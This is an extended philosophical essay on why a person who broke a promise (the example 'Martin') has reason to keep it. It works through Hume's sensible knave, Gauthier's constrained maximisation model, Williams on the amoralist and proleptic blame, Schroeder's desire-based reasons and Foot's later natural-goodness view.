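Hume writes that "interest is the first obligation to the performance of promises", and that a moral feeling joins it later. People come to approve of keeping promises because it serves the public, and parents and politicians encourage them to. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explains that self-interest stops being a reliable motive in a large society, where most people will never hear that someone has broken a promise. By then, many people have learned to dislike breaking promises whether or not anyone hears about it.

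### What the convention explains

The rules of promising are untidy, and Hume took this as evidence for his account. A man who says "I promise" while secretly intending not to commit himself has to keep his word, but a man who is obviously joking does not. If the obligation came from an act of the mind, the secret reservation ought to cancel it. Theologians accepted the corresponding conclusion about the sacraments, holding that a baptism is void if the priest secretly withholds his intention. Hume thought that they could be consistent because no public interest depended on the doctrine, whereas promises would be useless if a secret reservation could cancel them.

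In Hume's other example, a badly wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee has to pay it, while a man who promises money to a robber does not, although both promise out of fear for their lives. Hume concluded that only public convenience could explain the difference. This is less convincing, because the robber caused the danger and the surgeon didn't, and most people would think that reason enough to treat the two promises differently. Still, Hume can explain both this example and the secret reservation in the same way, while a critic probably needs two explanations.

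The convention also explains why Martin's promise doesn't lapse when he loses interest in keeping it. A promise that held only as long as the promiser felt like keeping it would give the other person no security, and there would be no point in asking for one. So a moral "ought" can apply to people whatever they want, as Foot said it does, and there need be nothing mysterious about this. The rule about the smoking room applied to members in the same way, but Martin's friend can explain what the rule about promises is for. (Anscombe, and later Foot, also argued from the human need for promises.)

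Hume also explained why promises seem mysterious. People feel obliged to keep them and cannot see how a form of words could have this effect, so they "feign" an act of the mind to explain it. In Hume's account, unlike Mandeville's, politicians only strengthen a feeling that people would have to some degree anyway, in support of a practice that benefits nearly everyone.

Hume can explain why people demand that Martin keep his promise, and why they are right to want him to, but this does not yet show that Martin has a reason to pay. He risks little by breaking his word, and he lacks the moral feeling that is supposed to motivate people when self-interest does not.

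### Can a practice be a source of reasons?

In *On Being Social in Metaethics* (2013), the Australian philosopher Kate Manne gave practices a larger role, proposing that social practices are a source of moral reasons. If she is right, Martin has a reason to pay because he took part in the practice of promising. His friend need not look for that reason in Martin's desires or in moral facts that exist independently of human life.

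Manne had already argued in her doctoral thesis, *Not by Reasons Alone*, that social life can guide people without their thinking about reasons. Everyone learns a stock of "do's and don'ts", which let people behave well by instinct even when they believe they have no reason to. Recognising who someone is can have the same effect. A father who hears his daughter crying at night gets up because she is his daughter, and it would be odd if he first had to notice that this was a reason. Manne offers this as an alternative to the idea, roughly McDowell's, that good people are intuitively sensitive to reasons. She thinks it accounts for a genuine kind of practical necessity.

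This seems to describe many honest debtors well, who see that a man is their creditor and pay him. It may also answer Foot's question about what "have to" could mean without force or penalty. A father who says he has to go to his daughter is neither confused nor obeying a law of reason. But Martin knows that the colleague is his creditor. If he has a reason to pay despite his indifference, it must come from the practice itself, as the later paper proposed.

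The obvious objection is that unjust practices would then give people moral reasons too. In the United States before the Civil War, returning people who had escaped slavery was a well-established practice, with laws, officials and rewards. If practices create moral reasons simply by existing, a sheriff had a moral reason to send a man back to his owner. A defender could say this reason was weak and easily outweighed by the man's claim to freedom. But it is hard to believe that the practice counted even slightly in favour of sending him back.

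It is more plausible that only some practices create reasons, but this view has to specify which ones. Wang (2024), *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms*, reviews Laura Valentini's book of the same title, which offers one way to do so. Valentini holds that people have a moral obligation to follow a social norm when and because they should respect the commitments of the people behind it, though other considerations may outweigh this obligation. This deals with the sheriff, since nobody has to respect a commitment to keeping other people enslaved. But the obligation then comes from a requirement of respect that the practice didn't create. Valentini is discussing when norms oblige people, not how to persuade an amoralist, and someone like Martin will want to know why he should respect anyone's commitments.

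Practices help determine what a person owes, even if they don't supply the original reason. Martin couldn't tell from respect for the colleague alone that he owes two hundred pounds rather than a tenth of his salary, or that he should pay by Friday rather than when he next has money to spare. He knows these things because he and the colleague used a form of words that both understood. Promising is the kind of social rule that Michael Smith thought people might need to make their moral reasons definite.

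Martin also differs from the man who escaped, who gained nothing from slavery and never agreed to it. Martin got his money only because people generally keep their promises. He is a free rider, someone who takes the benefits of a practice without doing his share to keep it going, so it is unfair of him not to pay. That gives him a reason to pay if he cares about fairness, but a free rider may understand the charge of unfairness and not mind it.

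### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a particularly intelligent free rider, the "sensible knave". The knave knows that society could not survive without respect for property. He also sees that a single dishonest act might make him much richer without noticeably harming society. He agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but thinks the wisest man follows the rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

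The knave is harder to answer than someone who despises promises. He wants the practice of promising to continue, and he would be alarmed if too many people behaved as he does. Explaining to him how promises benefit society is pointless, because he already relies on those benefits.

Hume raised the problem just after recommending his own theory for its good effects. He claimed to have removed the "dismal dress" in which clergymen and some philosophers had covered virtue, and to have shown that people's duties are also in their true interest. The knave was the only exception he admitted. Hume thought that a dangerous theory could still be true, but that anyone who published one should expect people to detest it. So, like Foot, he hoped that people would accept morality more readily if philosophers made it less forbidding, and he had no more evidence for this than she did.

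Hume admitted that it would be "a little difficult" to satisfy anyone who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer. A man who feels no revulsion at cheating has lost an important motive to be honest, and will probably behave accordingly. In Hume's view, honest people dislike treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and they need peace of mind and a clear conscience to be happy. They also have the satisfaction of seeing knaves ruin themselves. A man who means to cheat only moderately and in secret is tempted by an opportunity, goes too far and loses everyone's trust. Hume thought that even a knave who is never found out has given up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

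The warning about getting caught has little force in Martin's case, and people don't always spend dishonest money on toys. Martin might spend the two hundred pounds on a dentist. The argument from peace of mind is better, but it works only for people who already object to cheating, since anyone else can review his conduct contentedly. Nobody could become honest just to get this satisfaction, either, because a man who kept his promises only for a good feeling would have nothing to feel good about. Prichard's objection to self-interested answers applies here too.

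*Hume's Ethics* (2023) calls it debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer to the knave, and quotes a similar passage from the end of the *Treatise*, where Hume writes that a mind that has failed in its duty to mankind "will never be able to bear its own survey". This is surely not true of everyone, since some people swindle others and feel no guilt. In the later *Enquiry* he says only that *honest* people need to approve of their own conduct, which is more believable but gives the knave no reason to be honest.

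Earlier in the same section, Hume imagined a man who could design his own character. He thought this man would do well to choose kindness, because it is pleasant to feel and to remember, and because other people wish the kind man well but envy the rich one. According to Hume, most people already believe this, and if they neglect their duty to society, it is because they wish to be generous but do not find generosity in themselves.

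### Gauthier's model

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier asked a similar question about honesty, namely which disposition a person would choose if he wanted only to do well for himself. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), Gauthier was trying to answer the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who resembles the knave. The Foole sees why it is rational to make agreements but not why it is rational to keep them when breaking them would benefit him more. Moore, in *Gauthier contractarian morality*, explains that starting from self-interest is appealing because nobody finds it a puzzling motive. If moral rules further people's own interests, it is not hard to explain why they would follow them.

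Suppose two strangers agree to swap goods by post. Each must decide whether to send his parcel before knowing what the other has done. If both send their parcels, each gets something he prefers to what he gave up, worth 2/3 to him. If neither does, each keeps what he had, worth 1/3. If only one sends his parcel, he ends up with nothing, worth 0, and the other has both parcels, worth 1. Whatever the other does, each is better off not sending his own. Yet if both reason like this, they get 1/3 each when they could have had 2/3. Philosophers and economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

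Gauthier's "straightforward maximizer" always does whatever will benefit him most, so he will cheat in the parcel case. A "constrained maximizer" will keep a fair agreement even when she could gain by breaking it, provided she expects the other person to keep it too. She will send nothing to someone she thinks will cheat, and she wants a fair share of the gains. Gauthier measured what each person gives up in a bargain as a proportion of the most that person could have hoped to gain from it, and held that the largest of these proportions should be as small as possible. If two people can divide three hundred pounds only by agreeing on the split, each can hope for the whole sum, and the rule gives them a hundred and fifty each.

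The outcome then depends on how well people can tell cooperators from cheats. Gauthier assumed they can do this fairly well but not perfectly. Let *r* be the share of cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two cooperators who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a cheat who meets a cooperator exploits her. Let *u″* be the value of cooperating (2/3 here) and *u′* the value of not dealing at all (1/3).

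A cooperator can expect *u′* unless one of two things happens. If she meets another cooperator and they recognise each other, she gains the difference between *u″* and *u′*. If she meets a cheat who takes her in, she loses *u′*. On average she can expect:

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A cheat also expects *u′*, unless he meets a cooperator and takes her in, when he gets 1 instead. On average he can expect:

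*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Cooperators do better than cheats if the first amount is larger than the second. With the values in the parcel case, this happens when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population cooperates, *p* must be more than three times *q*.

| Share of cooperators (*r*) | Chance that two cooperators succeed (*p*) | Chance that a cheat succeeds (*q*) | A cooperator expects | A cheat expects |
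|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.560 | 0.573 |

In the first case, honesty pays because cooperators get many good bargains that cheats miss. In the second, people are worse at spotting cheats, so cheating pays better. In the third, cheats are so common that a cooperator would do better to deal with no one. In the last case, perhaps the most worrying, nine people in ten are honest, but cheating still has a slight advantage because there are so many honest people to exploit.

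The model makes Gauthier's claim quite precise. He claimed only that people with this disposition can expect to do better when there are enough of them and they are reasonably good at recognising one another, not that honesty is always to a person's advantage. The model also provides a better answer than Hume's to a knave who is bad at hiding his character. His character puts him at a disadvantage even if he never cheats anybody, because people will not deal with him.

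### What the model leaves out

The calculation compares dispositions, but Martin wants to know what to do on Friday. Perhaps he would have done better in life if he had become a constrained maximiser at twenty. But he already has the money, and by Gauthier's own figures a person gets more by exploiting a partner than by cooperating. Gauthier replied that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it.

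It may be useful to be someone who keeps agreements at a loss, but it doesn't follow that taking the loss is rational when the time comes. Similarly, a nervous man who has to give a speech may do better if he believes he is a brilliant speaker, but that doesn't make the belief reasonable. A defender can rightly say that nobody can have the disposition to keep agreements while planning to abandon it whenever keeping one would leave him worse off. This shows that Martin can't get the benefits of an honest character without the losses, but not that he has made a mistake if he never had that character and people trusted him anyway. Gauthier himself later gave up constrained maximisation.

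Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, found a different fault. After improving the model to allow for accidental exploitation, he argued that it works only for a single person entering a population of people who follow rules rather than choosing rationally for themselves. The formula treats the share of cooperators as fixed, but if everyone is deciding which sort of person to be, that share depends on what they decide. With the chances in the first row of the table, cooperating is the better choice only if more than a third of the population already cooperates. Honesty should spread above that level and die out below it. Gauthier argued that a population of constrained maximisers would be stable once it existed, but this does not explain how a society of cheats could become one. Hume made that change sound easy because he assumed that people would quickly notice their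 common interest and trust one another to act on it.

The argument gives a very good liar no reason to be honest, even though good liars can do the most harm by cheating. Suppose that the usual cheat deceives one cooperator in five, but Martin has an honest face and deceives nine out of ten. In a population that is half honest, his expected payoff is 0.633 if he cheats and only 0.433 if he cooperates. If nobody could ever tell cheats from cooperators, *p* and *q* would be equal, and cheating would have the higher expected payoff however many people were honest.

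The other gap concerns people with nothing to offer. Bargainers who care only about their own gain have no reason to make concessions to someone who can neither help nor harm them. Gauthier accepted that a morality of mutual advantage does not cover animals or people with very severe disabilities from birth. He did require that nobody bring gains made by force or fraud to the bargain, which protects the weak from some kinds of exploitation but does not entitle them to help. Hume had reached much the same conclusion in the *Enquiry*, where he imagined rational creatures living among human beings but too weak to resist them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice.

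Hume could at least appeal to humanity, since he never supposed that people are completely selfish. Gauthier kept other people's welfare out of his premises because he wanted an argument that would work on anyone, including those who do not care about others. But most people think a helpless person has a stronger moral claim on them than a useful one, and on Gauthier's theory the helpless have no claim at all. Even if Martin accepted every step of the argument, he would have no reason to keep a promise to a dying man with no friends.

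### Changing people and changing their circumstances

Reputation is not much help with some kinds of free riding. Suppose a coastal town is collecting money for a lifeboat that would make everyone safer. A selfish resident can reason that his ten pounds will be wasted if too few others give, and unnecessary if enough do. Bernard Williams discussed this problem at the end of *Internal and external reasons*. He thought that a selfish person has a reason to contribute only if his contribution might affect whether the total is reached.

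People with a sense of fairness avoid this problem. Williams summed up their reasoning as "somebody, but no reason to omit any particular body, so everybody". He thought that having this motive is not irrational, and that people who have it have reason to encourage it in others. They don't need to prove to a selfish man that he ought to give, because they can bring up their children to be fair, and those children will have an internal reason to contribute as adults. This is close to the second stage of Hume's account, in which education makes people value keeping faith for itself.

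Peter Railton, an American moral realist, also proposed changing people's circumstances. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he identified moral rightness roughly with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. Whether an act is right therefore does not depend on what the agent wants, although whether the agent has a reason to do it may. Railton accepted that doing the right thing is not always rational for everyone. He suggested that people unhappy about this could try to change the way they live so that moral conduct would more often be rational given their actual aims.

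Gauthier's model shows how this might work. If the two strangers in the parcel case use an agent who holds both parcels until the second one arrives, a cheat will seldom succeed. Lowering *q* from 0.2 to 0.05 in the first row of the table raises a cooperator's expected utility to 0.458 and reduces a cheat's to 0.350. References and public ratings of sellers also help, by making it easier for honest people to find one another. If Martin had signed a contract that his colleague could enforce from abroad, he would have had a plain selfish reason to pay on Friday.

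Prichard's man who pays his bills because he fears the county court is no more honest for it, but his creditors get their money. For the colleague, that may be what matters most. Arrangements like these also make honesty less of a sacrifice for people who already care about it, since they lose less to cheats. But watching people more closely has drawbacks, and a town that recorded every broken promise would not be a pleasant place to live.

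A society can also use these methods for bad ends. Rewards for returning people who had escaped from slavery made it rational for a greedy man to hunt them down. A better society can use laws and rewards to protect people too weak to bargain for protection. But someone with power has to want those laws and care about more than what the weak can do for him in return.

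## What can be said about a person who does not care?

If reasons depend on what people care about, the people who treat others worst may have the least reason to stop. Bernard Williams discussed a case much more serious than Martin's debt, in which a man treats his wife badly and has no concern for her. Most people want to say that he has a reason to treat her better. Williams thought that all reasons are internal, so he could say this only if something in the man's motivational set supported it.

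Williams tried to show how much people can still say to such a man. The American philosopher Mark Schroeder argued that the man's desires support moral reasons, whatever those desires are. Both tied people's reasons to their own concerns. Philippa Foot eventually gave up that view and based moral reasons on what human beings in general need.

### The gangster and his mother

Williams's chapter *The amoralist*, which opens his book *Morality* (1972), begins with two people who might ask "Why should I do anything?" One is in despair and finds everything meaningless. Someone may find a thing he is prepared to care about, but that is not arguing him into caring. "What he needs", Williams wrote, "is help, or hope, not reasonings." The other, the amoralist, is defiant and wants to know why there is anything he *ought* to do.

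Pomona College's *Amoralism and Subjectivism* (2022) explains that a consistent amoralist cannot resent or disapprove of how others behave. He may dislike being cheated, but resentment would imply that the cheat ought not to have done it. He also cannot think of himself as a finer human being than the timid people who follow the rules, because Williams believed that ideas of human excellence rest ultimately on what other people need. The amoralist might say that he only does what everyone else would do if they dared. Williams thought this was false, because moral considerations play "an important, formative, but often insecure role" in most people's lives, and there is no reason to suppose that people are really quite different underneath.

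Williams's model for the amoralist was a gangster in a film, ruthless in business but fond of his mother. When she is ill, he looks after her because she needs him, and moral people think this way too. But the gangster thinks this way about very few people, and only when he feels like it. He lacks a sense of fairness and sympathy for strangers. Williams thought he could acquire both by extending his imagination and his sympathies, without anyone having to defeat him in argument. A psychopath who cares about nobody has no sympathies to extend. But Williams did not think it mattered to morality whether anyone could prove such people irrational.

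The gangster is unfair, and in a way inconsistent, since other people's mothers fall ill too. But he hasn't contradicted himself, because he can answer that this one is *his* mother, and most decent people also do more for their own mothers than for strangers.

Martin's friend could try the approach Williams suggested. If Martin's sister were stranded abroad, he would send her money because she needed it, and the friend can ask him to think of the colleague in the same way. If this makes Martin care about the colleague's trouble, he had an internal reason to pay all along. If it does not, his love for his sister shows only that he can care about somebody, as did many slaveholders who were devoted fathers.

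### Blame and the wish for respect

Williams discussed the husband who does not care about his wife in "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame" (1989). The legal philosopher John Gardner quotes the argument Williams had to answer. According to that argument, we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even though he has no motivation to be concerned about her. So if blame always implies that the person had a reason to act differently, in this case it seems to imply an external reason.

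Gardner uses the passage to illustrate scepticism about standards that apply to people whether or not they accept them. That makes Williams sound more sceptical than he was, since he did not doubt that the husband fell short of some standards. *Morality without Categoricity* (Ventham, 2023) quotes a passage in which Williams listed things he was willing to call the man, including "ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish, brutal". The only thing he refused to add was that the man "has a reason to be nicer".

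Three husbands illustrate his account of blame. The first loves his wife but has fallen into the habit of snapping at her. He had a reason to be kinder, and blaming him reminds him of it, rather like advice that comes too late.

The second husband does not care about his wife, but he wants his brother's respect. The brother tells him that he ought to be ashamed, which implies that he had a reason to behave better. Williams admitted, in a passage central to Bagley's *Properly Proleptic Blame* (2017), that "in a direct sense this may not have been true". But once the husband understands what his brother expects of him, his wish for respect gives him a reason, and in a way the brother's claim has become true. Williams called this kind of blame "proleptic", meaning that people speak as if something were already so, partly in the hope of making it so.

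The third husband does not care about his wife or anyone's good opinion. Williams thought that people tend to stop blaming a man like this and see him as hopeless or dangerous.

Miranda Fricker develops the proleptic idea in *What's the Point of Blame?* (2016). In her view, the point of telling wrongdoers that we blame them is to bring their moral understanding closer to ours. The second husband may feel a little sorry because his brother is angry, then begin to question what he did, and come closer to seeing his wife's unhappiness as a reason. It is believable that some people improve this way. A boy who returns a stolen bicycle because he can't face his grandmother may later think about the child who owned it.

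The mechanism works only if the husband respects the right people. If his friends admire men who keep their wives in order, his wish for their respect gives him a reason to go on as he is. His wife can blame him, but he is unlikely to respect someone he treats with contempt, so the person with the best right to complain may be the one whose complaint does least to give him a reason to change. And if he mistreats her only in private, he needs to want to deserve his brother's respect, because merely wanting to have it gives him a motive for keeping quiet.

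Williams's account also raises Foot's worry about deception, since the brother tells the husband that he had a reason when he may not have had one. Williams himself called this a fiction. He wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that at its best the fiction helps to bridge the gap between reasoning with people and forcing them, through "continuous recruitment into a deliberative community", but that at its worst it encourages people to mistake their own fear and resentment for "the voice of the Law". The fiction seems to work fairly well even when exposed. If the husband learned that his brother had been speaking proleptically, he might be annoyed, but he would still know and mind that his brother thought badly of him.

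### An invitation to care

Even when the wish for respect gives someone a reason to act differently, it may be the wrong kind of reason. An apology such as "If I'd known it bothered you so much, I wouldn't have done it" often makes things worse, because it leaves out whether the act was wrong. Bagley, who credits this objection to the American philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, thinks we can instead blame wrongdoers in a way that asks them to recognise the considerations they ignored. He calls this "addressed blame". The husband would have to see that his wife's unhappiness matters, and not just that his brother is cross.

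This leads to a dilemma. If sound deliberation would bring the husband to recognise that his wife's unhappiness matters, then he has only made a mistake, and it is hard to see why anyone should be hostile to him when they could help him think more clearly. If it would not, then he is what Williams called a "hard case", and anger seems a waste of effort.

Bagley avoids the problem by denying that there is always a fact about what a person would conclude. People's values are often vague in much the way the word "bald" is. A man with a little hair counts as bald on some reasonable definitions and not on others. A man who believes in both kindness and authority might make those values more precise in several ways, all consistent with what he already cares about. His wife's unhappiness would weigh heavily with him on some of these versions but not on others. Until he settles the matter, it is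 indeterminate whether he has a strong reason to treat her better.

Bagley's example comes from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Margaret asks her husband, Henry Wilcox, to let her sister Helen spend one night at his first wife's cottage. He refuses because Helen has had an affair, although he was unfaithful to his first wife. Margaret calls him "criminally muddled" and demands that he see the connection between the two affairs. At first he can only stammer that the cases are different. Then he finds his answer and accuses her of blackmail. Margaret lets go of his hands and stops being angry, and when she next sees him she tells him she means to leave. On Bagley's reading, Henry could have accepted the connection or rejected it without being untrue to himself. Margaret was angry while this was undecided, and hoped her anger would help him decide well.

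Telling someone "you have a reason" can be an invitation, or a demand, to deliberate in a certain way, rather than a report of what is already in their motivational set. This helps Williams answer Derek Parfit's complaint that, on Williams's view, a claim about someone's reasons is only a prediction of what that person would choose after thinking clearly.

There have to be limits on which invitations count. Michael Smith imagined someone who, on picturing a lawn with exactly 1,346,117 blades of grass, at once wants there to be such a lawn. Nobody would say that this person had a reason to make one. Bagley rules the desire out because no sensible way of making the person's existing values more precise would include it. Williams suggested another test, whether a well-informed adviser could lead the person to the conclusion honestly and without manipulation. This partly answers Cohon's complaint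 that Williams never said which ways of acquiring a motive are rational. It also makes ethical ideas like honesty part of the account of what a reason is, so nobody could use that account to prove the value of honesty from scratch, which Williams was not trying to do.

De Mesel (2020), in *Addressed Blame and Hostility*, thinks Bagley misdescribes Margaret. Being ready to oppose someone *if* he refuses is not yet hostility, and an open question about his values is no more a reason for hostility than for kindness. Margaret also does not sound as if she is asking an open question, since she calls Henry stupid, cruel and contemptible. De Mesel suggests that she is accusing Henry while allowing him to appeal. This seems closer to the scene and to how most angry people sound. It also fits the husband better, since a friend who confronts him has usually already judged what he did and hopes to hear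 something that will change that judgement.

The awkward consequence is that, if it was indeterminate whether Henry had a strong reason to say yes, he would seem able to get rid of any such reason by deliberately making himself stop caring about his wife's unhappiness. Bagley can say that Margaret now knows what sort of man he is and is right to leave. That is some comfort to her, but most people would also say that Henry had the reason all along.

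### When blame gives out

The third husband would not be moved by any of this. Bagley thinks that once people know someone is a hard case, they should stop addressing their anger to him, because doing so lets him go on hurting them and treats his indifference as worth their attention. They can instead reject him or feel contempt for him, which may be harsher than anger. The philosopher Gary Watson wrote about Robert Harris, a murderer whose heartlessness disgusted even the other prisoners. One of them told a reporter, "we don't want to deal with him in here".

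*Indifference as excuse* (2023) argues that the more wrongdoers act from indifference, the *less* they are blameworthy in a properly interpersonal way, contrary to the usual view that people deserve more blame the less they care. This comes close to saying that the most callous people get off most lightly. It sounds less shocking because it is limited to interpersonal blame, which leaves room for other responses. The wife can leave her husband, her friends can shun him, and the police can arrest him, whether or not anyone thinks it worth reproaching him first.

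Skorupski (2009), in *Internal Reasons and the Scope of Blame*, observes that Williams often worked his claim about internal reasons into a model of practical reasons derived from Hume, and suggests that this is not the best place to start when asking whom we may blame. Ng (2022), in *Blame Without Reasons*, keeps Williams's view of reasons but questions the link between reasons and blame. She finds the appeal to proleptic reasons unconvincing and proposes looking at the practice of blaming people rather than at what blame is for. On her view, blaming someone does not imply that they had a reason to act otherwise, so people can go on blaming the third husband even if all reasons are internal.

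An advantage of Ng's proposal is that nobody has to tell the husband something that may be untrue. It would also fit Foot's 1972 position, on which the husband is a villain whether or not he has a reason to change. But people who blame him usually want him to answer for what he did, and answering normally means giving reasons. If he says "I had no reason to do anything else", Ng's blamer can agree and still blame him. The German philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter, whom Ventham quotes, calls that sort of criticism "blatantly incoherent".

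Ventham does not think it is. She points out that we criticise birds for being loud and storms for damaging trees, although neither has any reason to do otherwise. This shows that criticism need not imply a reason, but it doesn't help much with the husband, because nobody expects a storm to feel ashamed. Her other suggestion is more useful. A man who drops litter and doesn't care about clean streets may pick it up when someone objects, because he does not want to look bad. If enough people show him what they value, he may come to value it too. This is Williams's mechanism again, and it can work here because the stakes are small.

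Ventham goes further than Foot did. She holds that people with no moral desires have no moral obligations in the full sense, though we can still measure them against moral rules. She compares them to small children, whom we train by telling them what they "ought" to do before they have any real obligations, and to foreigners who live outside the reach of a country's laws. The comparison with children is hard to accept, because a two-year-old who bites his sister does not understand what he is doing, while the third husband understands it very well and may have chosen his insults with care.

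### Reasons that any desire would support

Schroeder hoped to avoid these difficulties by showing that even the third husband's own desires give him a reason to treat his wife better. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) he defended the theory that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote something they desire. An action promotes an outcome if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would. In his standard example, there will be dancing at a party tonight, and Ronnie loves dancing but Bradley can't stand it. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps explain why going would promote his desire to dance, but it is no such reason for Bradley.

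So far this is close to the simple view that Williams called sub-Humean. Schroeder's new idea was that a reason may depend on desires without depending on any particular one, just as a shop with a thousand regular customers doesn't depend on any one of them. If a fact helps to explain why an act would promote *whatever* a person might want, then everyone who wants anything has a reason to do it. They do not lose the reason by losing a desire, because all their other desires support it too.

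There may well be reasons like this for getting one's facts straight. Knowing what day it is helps both a man who wants to grow leeks and a man who wants to rob a bank. But the theory requires much more for moral reasons. The wife's unhappiness has to help explain why treating her better would promote the husband's desires, whatever they are. Schroeder only sketched how moral reasons might have such wide support.

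If a man wanted only for his wife to be miserable, making her happy could hardly promote what he wanted, so his desire would not give him a reason to do it. Schroeder could reply that nobody has just one desire. That is surely true, but it makes the universality of moral reasons depend on what people happen to be like, which Kant wanted to avoid.

Stuart (2022), in *Externalism or Bust*, holds that a moral reason must apply to people whatever their motives, carry more than negligible weight, and have the right grounding. A miserly billionaire, for example, has a moral reason to give some of his surplus to people in desperate need, however little he wants to. Stuart argues that Schroeder's theory cannot supply such reasons, and that no theory that ties reasons to motivation is likely to do better.

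The worry about grounding is that Schroeder's reasons depend on the wrong thing. If the husband's reason to stop hurting his wife ultimately depends on his desire for a new car, he seems to have missed the point as badly as the man who is sorry only because someone complained. Schroeder answered that the desire is a background condition that makes the fact a reason, and is not part of the reason. A train's leaving is a reason for a passenger to run only because he wants to catch it, but as he runs he is thinking about the train and not about his desires. In the same way, a husband could be kind to his wife simply because she was unhappy.

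This shows that Schroeder's theory need not make people self-absorbed. It doesn't answer the objection, though, because we can still ask *why* the wife's unhappiness is a reason for her husband. On Schroeder's theory, it is a reason because it helps explain how kindness would get him something he wants. Watkins and FitzPatrick accused Korsgaard of giving an explanation about the wrong person, and the accusation seems just as fair here.

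A theory on which any desire can support a reason produces a great many reasons, and some may carry very little weight. Schroeder accepted, for instance, that you have a reason to eat your car, since it contains the iron you need. He thought that we deny this because the reason is so bad. But if the husband's reason to be kind to his wife is no better, it does little to show that he should be kind to her.

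Schroeder avoided that result by denying that a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it. In his view, one reason outweighs another if it is correct to give it more weight when deliberating, and this is correct because of further reasons that everyone who deliberates has. So a weak desire can support a strong reason. This fits some ordinary judgements, since a man with only a slight interest in his health may have a very good reason to see a doctor. But the further reasons must also depend on desires, and nothing guarantees that they will favour the wife. And if the strength of a desire makes no difference to the strength of a reason, it is less clear why the husband should need a desire at all to have a reason.

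### Foot changes her mind again

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot abandoned the view that had made her famous, that a person has reason to be moral only if it serves his desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument by the American philosopher Warren Quinn changed her mind. If practical rationality consists only in satisfying one's desires, then a man with vile desires is rational so long as he satisfies them efficiently, and may even be irrational if he holds back. Yet people usually think of rationality as having authority over how to live, almost as a master virtue. Quinn doubted that it could have that status if it allowed any end, however vile.

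This need not persuade a follower of Williams, who can say that rationality is more like intelligence, which is good to have but makes a cruel man worse. Foot needed to show that we do not already think of rationality that way, so she appealed to how people judge foolish behaviour. When a woman risks her whole future for some trivial pleasure, we call her foolish even if she cares more about the pleasure at the moment. We make this judgement without first consulting a theory that bases reasons on present desires, and if such a theory implies that she is behaving sensibly, we change the theory. Foot asked why cruelty and injustice should be any different.

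This removed the oddity of her earlier exception for self-interest. She now held that self-interest, desire, morality, family and friendship all provide reasons, and that none of them depends on another for its authority. Moral reasons do not always outweigh the others. It may be rational to break a trivial promise for an unexpected chance to do something one has always longed to do.

In one of her last essays, Foot discussed a farm boy from the Sudetenland, a German-speaking region of Czechoslovakia, who was about to die for refusing to serve in the SS. He wrote to his family that he and a friend "would rather die than stain our consciences". On her earlier view, he had a reason to refuse because he cared about his conscience, but another boy who cared only about staying alive would have had no reason to. She now wanted to say that refusing was rational for anyone in his position.

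### What human beings need

Foot found support for this in the way people judge living things. We cannot recognise something as an organism without some idea of the kind of life it belongs to, a point she took from her former student Michael Thompson. A fern can grow badly in a way that a rubbish heap cannot, and to tell the fern's growth from a blight on it we have to know how ferns live. Facts about how a kind of creature lives therefore set standards for its members. Not every departure from the usual pattern is a defect, as a blue tit without the blue patch on its head may get on well. But an owl that cannot see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night.

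Some standards concern how creatures behave towards one another. Wolves hunt in packs, and Foot wrote that a wolf which eats its share of the kill without joining the hunt is as defective as one that cannot run. Unlike wolves, human beings act on reasons, since they "go for what they see as good". So they can be defective in how they respond to reasons, and Foot thought that vices were defects of this sort. We hold people responsible for their vices, but not for bad eyesight.

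Her account of promises comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. In "On Promising and Its Justice" (1969), Anscombe argued that people constantly need to get one another to do things, and can't always do it by force or by relying on affection. A dying mother may need someone to bring up her child, and she won't be there to ask for new shoes when the child needs them. Promises make such arrangements possible. Following Aristotle, Anscombe called a thing necessary, in one sense of the word, if some good cannot be had without it. Human beings need promises in this sense, as plants need water.

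Hume started from much the same facts, but he was left with the problem of the knave, who could gain by cheating. Anscombe and Foot considered what human beings need rather than what the knave could gain. If human life depends on people being able to bind themselves by giving their word, then a person whose word does not bind him lacks something that human beings need, just as an owl that cannot see in the dark lacks something that owls need.

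Foot illustrated this with a story that the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin told about an explorer. The explorer had promised a Malay servant, who was afraid of cameras, never to take his picture. One day he found the man asleep and longed to photograph him. The servant would never have known, but the explorer remembered his promise and kept it. Although it is hard to name any harm a photograph would have done, Foot thought he acted well, because human beings need to be able to trust one another even when nobody is watching.

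Keeping a promise can require a great sacrifice, though it did not for the explorer. Foot's friend Peter Geach remarked that people need virtues as bees need stings, even though a bee may die by stinging. So Foot no longer had to argue, as she did in 1959, that justice benefits the just person.

Critics sometimes think she reduced goodness to survival and reproduction. She denied this, and pointed out that choosing not to have children is not a defective choice, although being unable to have them is a defect. What counts as a good human life depends partly on what human beings can see as worth having.

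### Why should the standards of the species matter to him?

In an essay for a volume in Foot's honour (1995), John McDowell imagined a wolf that had acquired reason and could stand back from its instincts and ask why it should join the hunt. If told that wolves need to hunt together, it could agree that this is how wolves live, notice that the others will hunt whether it joins them or not, and go back to sleep. Martin can likewise grant that human beings need promises, and even that he is a defective human being, and still ask what that has to do with two hundred pounds.

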